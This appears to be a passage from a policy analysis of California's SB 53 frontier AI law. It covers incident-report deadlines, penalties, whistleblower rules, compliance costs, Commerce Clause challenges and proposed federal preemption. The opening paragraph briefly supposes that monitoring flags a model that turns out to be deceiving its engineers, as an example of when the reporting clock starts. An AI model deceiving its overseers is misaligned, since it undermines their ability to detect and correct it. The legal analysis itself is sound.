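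BSA raised the harder question of when the 15 days begin. The law counts from "discovering" an incident but does not define the word. Suppose a monitoring system flags odd behaviour on 1 March, engineers suspect on 5 March that the model is deceiving them, and they confirm it on 25 March. The report could be due on 16 March, 20 March or 9 April. A cautious company will count from the earliest date and may report events that turn out not to be incidents, which is the over-reporting BSA predicted.

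### Penalties and the right to cure

The 8 July version of the bill left the penalty amount blank. In a letter four days later, the coalition asked for a 60-day right to cure, which would let a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within that time. The committee's July amendments allowed 30 days for the mildest violations and set three tiers of penalties. In September Wiener replaced the tiers with a single maximum.

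| Violation | July maximum | September maximum, now law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation | $1 million, no right to cure |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 | $1 million, no right to cure |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million, then $10 million for repeats | $1 million, no right to cure |

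The committee listed the reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made to address opposition concerns. The reduction benefits companies that knowingly and repeatedly endanger people, but the maximum for a clerical mistake rose a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million.

Suppose a large developer accidentally publishes a revised safety document five days late. Under the July text, it would have owed nothing if this was its first such violation, because publishing within the cure period counted as a cure. Under the enacted law, the Attorney General can sue over the same delay, and the developer has no right to avoid a penalty by fixing the problem.

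The coalition's September complaint about "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" has some substance, but the wording exaggerates. The law caps the fine at $1 million per violation and ties it to "the severity of the violation", so a court would be unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a document that was a few days late. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The coalition's best point was that the right to cure was missing. The state could have restored it for late paperwork without giving up much.

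The coalition did better on false statements. The July text banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the speaker's state of mind, and the coalition wanted the ban limited to intentional or at least reckless ones. The law now exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* suggested that companies would respond by talking less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where they don't have to mention it.

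### Whistleblowers

The July bill protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as well as ordinary employees if they worked on catastrophic risk. The coalition warned of abuse that could expose trade secrets, and said that calling contractors "employees" might confuse their legal status elsewhere. It proposed a new term, "covered person", that would have included both employees and contractors. Wiener went further and removed contractors altogether. The committee pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) therefore have no protection under these rules.

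In September the coalition argued instead that one industry should not have its own whistleblower law. California already protects employees who report illegal acts or unsafe working conditions, and the coalition praised the existing rules as clear because they are tied to illegality. But the Working Group had identified the tie to illegality as a gap. A company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it might have no protection. SB 53 narrows the gap by making it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework. Its whistleblower rules also cover dangers that involve no violation.

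The coalition called the test for those dangers, a "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety", inherently subjective. That objection is hard to reconcile with its claim, in the same passage, that existing federal law is adequate because it protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety".

*More on SB 53* objected that the law gives employees a "layoff shield". An employee who alleges retaliation can ask a court to block a dismissal by showing "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation occurred, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The law lets a company dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, but once an employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A company making ordinary redundancies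 in its safety team would therefore have reason to keep careful records.

### How much compliance costs

The associations objected to the burden of compliance, but BSA and CTA gave no cost estimate for SB 53, and there is none in the long passages that the committee reprinted from Chamber of Progress and the coalition. CTA's letter cites a cost of up to $1 billion from a CalChamber analysis, but that figure is for SB 7, a separate bill about automated decisions in the workplace.

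The official estimates cover only the state's own spending. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's floor analysis cited a forecast that OES might need a few million dollars a year to handle incident reports and internal-use summaries. The Department of Justice might need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to enforce the law. Developers' costs would consist mostly of staff time and legal advice. Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it already did, which suggests that its extra cost was modest, but a company with less detailed safety documents would have had more to write.

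Better evidence on the reporting burden should be available from 2027. Starting on 1 January 2027, OES must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. If OES receives many trivial notices, BSA's fear of over-reporting will look justified even under the narrower definition. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the thresholds are also due by 1 January 2027.

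## The case against a state law: patchwork, federal preemption and the Commerce Clause

Some opponents of SB 53 would have objected however it was drafted, because they thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. They argued that companies would struggle with different rules in different states, that Congress should make one rule for the whole country, and that the Constitution already forbids some state rules even if Congress does nothing. These claims are easy to confuse, but someone could accept that differing rules are expensive and still think California's law is constitutional and worth having until Congress passes a law.

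### Differing state rules and a national law

In its August letter to Newsom, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote that regulation this broad "should be a federal issue" because AI is so important to national strategy, and that a patchwork of state rules for AI models does nothing for consumers. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) also favoured a national law. After the signing, Vanessa Day of the American Innovators Network asked for a "clear and consistent federal framework", and Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) called recent House and Senate talks about a federal standard "an encouraging step forward". Lima-Strong took McCune's remark as a hint that Congress might override California. In the three statements we can read in full, CTA, Day and McCune do not claim that SB 53 is unconstitutional.

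The cost of a patchwork depends on how much the rules differ. If ten states require a company to publish its safety framework and all accept the same document, the tenth law adds little beyond a lawyer's time to check it. If the ten define a reportable incident differently and set different deadlines, the company needs staff who can work out within days which incidents it must report to which states. Contradictory rules would be worst, because obeying one state's law would mean breaking another's. CTA's only example of another state's rules for AI models was a New York bill, the RAISE Act, and a developer could have obeyed both that bill and SB 53 by following the stricter rule wherever they differed.

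Congress had not passed a national law in 2025, and Wiener and Anthropic both gave this as a reason for California to act. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office likewise blamed "the failure of the federal government" for a gap that SB 53 would fill. That July, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opposing a state law until Congress acts means, in practice, asking for no binding rule in the meantime. That is a reasonable position for anyone who thinks the disclosures are useless, but their objection would also apply to a federal law requiring them.

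### Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional argument

The constitutional claim came from a16z, which made it most fully in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a post published on 2 September 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. The post never mentions SB 53. It refers to "proposals in California and New York", but the California bill it analyses is AB 1018, which would have made developers test for discriminatory effects. Its other examples are New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 205, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The argument therefore has to be adapted to SB 53, and some of it does not apply.

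The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It bars states from favouring their own businesses over outsiders, from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, and from regulating conduct in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy relied on the second and third rules and set aside the first because few AI bills favour in-state businesses.

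Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, courts strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In a16z's panel discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave the example of an Iowa ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard elsewhere in the Midwest. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads into smaller trucks. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but it allowed 55-foot trailers, and the court did not believe these were any safer.

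The other limit concerns where the regulated conduct happens. Perault and Ramaswamy cited a 2025 federal appeals court decision against a Minnesota law on insulin prices. The law controlled what manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in sales outside Minnesota, if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan.

The main obstacle to their argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. Perault and Ramaswamy explained the result partly by the choices farmers had. They could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. Farmers could also pass on at least some of the cost to customers.

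They argued that AI developers, especially small ones, often lack these choices. A developer cannot be sure that its model stays out of a given state, and one that releases a model openly cannot control where people use it. A developer also cannot write a risk assessment that covers only New York. Many people use AI models for free, so the developer may have no price to raise.

The post argued that small companies suffer more, citing a study that found their profits fell by 12% after Europe's privacy law was enacted, while large companies' profits fell by less than 5%. It added that start-ups often have no general counsel or head of policy, and that assessing catastrophic harms takes time away from work on routine safety problems that affect more people.

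The post also raised compelled speech, citing rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that comparable disclosure laws for social media burdened free speech. Perault and Ramaswamy set aside the First Amendment question and argued that a court weighing a law's burdens under *Pike* should include the duty to speak about safety.

The post misdescribes *Ross* in two places. It says a majority found the burden on commerce insufficient, but Mezzina told a16z's panel that only four justices took that view and five disagreed. This error makes a challenge to a state law look harder than it is. The post also says four dissenters led by Chief Justice John Roberts would have invalidated the law, but they would have sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the burden against the benefits. That error makes a challenge look easier than it is.

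### How far the argument fits SB 53

Perault and Ramaswamy objected that New York's bill counted the cost of training a model wherever the training took place, so a company could come under the law without doing anything in New York. SB 53 likewise counts computing operations toward its 10^26 threshold wherever the data centre is, and its revenue test isn't limited to money earned in California. But a threshold only decides who must comply, and Mezzina reads *Ross* to mean that a state law does not fail merely because it has practical effects elsewhere.

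He thought *Ross* left open whether a state can directly regulate conduct in another state. California may ban the sale of certain pork in its own shops, even if farmers in Iowa have to change their barns. It is much less clear that California could make it illegal to raise pigs cruelly in Iowa if the pork later reached California.

SB 53 is most open to challenge over its reach outside California. Perault, who chaired the panel, noted that no provision limits the law to models developed or deployed in the state. Read literally, it would require a large developer in Seattle to publish a framework even if the company kept its models out of California. That looks more like regulating production in another state than sales in California. Another panellist, Allon Kedem, suggested that a court could avoid the constitutional problem by reading the law as covering only what happens within California,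 as courts sometimes do with broadly worded state laws.

In practice, the objection that California is regulating beyond its borders may seldom arise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and the California Governor's Office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there. These companies could not easily make that objection. The best challenger would be a large developer based elsewhere that does little business in the state.

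Perault and Ramaswamy were right that a company cannot split this kind of disclosure by state. Mezzina described a case in which CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on its online videos, and California answered that CNN could detect visitors from the state and show captions only to them. A developer could likewise hide its safety framework from everyone outside California, but that would not reduce its work, because the framework describes how the company handles its models everywhere. The duty is still much lighter than the one in *Ross*, where farmers had to change how they kept their animals. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety practices, describes them and then has to follow what it wrote. Publishing the description once serves readers in every state.

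The figures on small companies apply poorly to SB 53 because Europe's privacy law covers businesses of all sizes, while SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves wrote that such requirements "might not be so significant" for companies with hundreds of lawyers. Their point about free products is also weaker here, since a company above that threshold has revenue even if it offers some products for free.

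They thought a state's power to stop a model's release was the bigger threat to start-ups. New York's bill at the time barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 gives California no power to block a release. William Jay, the third lawyer on the panel, raised the milder concern that more than one of these state laws barred a company from marketing a model until it had filed its disclosures. SB 53 does require the transparency report by the time of release, so a developer that skips it breaks the law by releasing the model. However, the developer faces only a possible fine, and the model stays on the market. Jay conceded that such paperwork might not be a huge obstacle if a court were only weighing burdens against benefits.

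Compelled speech is a more serious issue for SB 53, which consists largely of disclosures. A company must publish its thinking about catastrophic risk, a subject the legislature chose, even if its managers consider such risk far-fetched, though it can choose its own thresholds and wording. This objection belongs in a First Amendment case. It adds little to an argument about interstate commerce, because the burden on speech is the same for a company in San Francisco as for one in Seattle.

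Perault and Ramaswamy argued that procedural rules might not make anyone safer, since a malicious developer could complete the paperwork and release a harmful model anyway. Their argument has some force against SB 53, which lets each company write its own rules. But a court applying *Pike* asks whether the burden is *clearly* excessive relative to the law's benefits, and when the burden is mostly writing and reporting, a modest benefit may be enough. SB 53 would probably survive that test. The outcome of a challenge from an out-of-state developer over the law's reach would be harder to predict.

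### The room SB 53 leaves for federal rules

SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This prevents a patchwork within California, but the associations were complaining about differences between states. Another provision makes the law inapplicable where federal law preempts it. The state gives up nothing by including this provision, because the Constitution already puts valid federal law above state law.

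The provision with practical value lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell OES that it will follow the federal standard, and following it counts as complying with California's. If the developer falls short of the federal standard, it also violates California's law.

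In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had made comparable commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice for AI. But the final law gives no credit for following European rules, and its federal option covers incident reports but not the safety framework, the transparency report or the summaries on internal use. The option takes effect only once a suitable federal standard exists and OES designates it. Still, OpenAI probably had this option in mind when it praised the law's path toward "harmonization with the federal government".

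Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, pointed to the same provision as proof that the law would spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He said California would need to align its rules if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", and he asked the legislature to watch for them. In a statement the next day, Day credited him with recognising that "lasting solutions must come from the federal level". That reading was generous because, although Newsom wanted national standards, he offered to align with them only if they were at least as protective as SB 53, and he presented the law as a blueprint for other governments in the meantime.

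### New York, the White House and the courts

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York's bill was still quite different. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) compared the two and concluded that California had traded away safety and liability provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that modelled it largely on SB 53. The amendments replaced the training-cost threshold with a $500 million revenue test and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, resolving two of a16z's main complaints about the bill.

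New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days in ordinary cases, and it created its own oversight office. A developer can base its published documents for both states on the same work, but it has to design its incident process around New York's deadline and report to two governments. That is a real burden, though far smaller than the word "patchwork" suggests. Illinois has since added a third frontier-developer law, SB 315, and each new state law could add more differences.

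On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling White House officials to recommend a law that would override state rules conflicting with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge some of them in court. It could not cancel SB 53 by itself, because a president can't set aside a state law merely by disagreeing with it.

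In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, partly on Commerce Clause grounds. xAI has also challenged a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state had asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal. Neither case is about SB 53, but the California one is closer because the law it challenges also requires AI developers to disclose information.

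A week after the Colorado suit, a16z's Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argued in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. They noted that nobody has settled whether costs become "clearly excessive" at $2, $3 or $4 for every $1 of benefit. They wanted legislatures to attach estimates of costs and benefits to AI bills, and federal agencies to publish their own. Their September post had lacked such data too, and its figures on regulatory cost came from Europe's privacy law and from an estimate of what AB 1018 would cost local agencies in California.

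Ramaswamy and Perault accepted that missing evidence could lead courts to uphold a costly law or strike down a useful one. In a case about SB 53, it would probably help California, because the challenger would have to show that the burden was excessive, and neither CTA nor BSA estimated what the law would cost companies.

### Whether Congress will displace SB 53

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The 2026 proposals were more substantial because several paired preemption with federal safety duties.

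In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the wording could displace all three states' frontier-developer laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because its preemption is so sweeping.

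The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and introduced a new version of the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would still have barred states from imposing their own duties on auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws, as the kind of statute the clause was meant to preempt.

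The July bill would have replaced the patchwork on these subjects with a single national rule, but the associations might not have welcomed it, because its duties were heavier than California's. It would have required yearly independent audits of large developers, which BSA and CTA had opposed in California and Wiener had removed. It counted any unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, so accidental access by an employee, the example BSA had raised, would have become reportable again. Breaking its disclosure or audit rules could have cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the order.

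Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market of private assessors it relied on would take years to build.

Proposals to override the states continued into the autumn. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would do so while giving Washington power to stop unsafe models. In October, Politico published a bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would have displaced SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The company had always said it preferred federal rules, so the two positions are compatible, but Hashim considered its draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal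 affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

By December the main bills had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them, so SB 53 remains in force. If one became law as written, California could keep any rule stricter than the federal one, and a large developer might have to comply with both federal and state rules.
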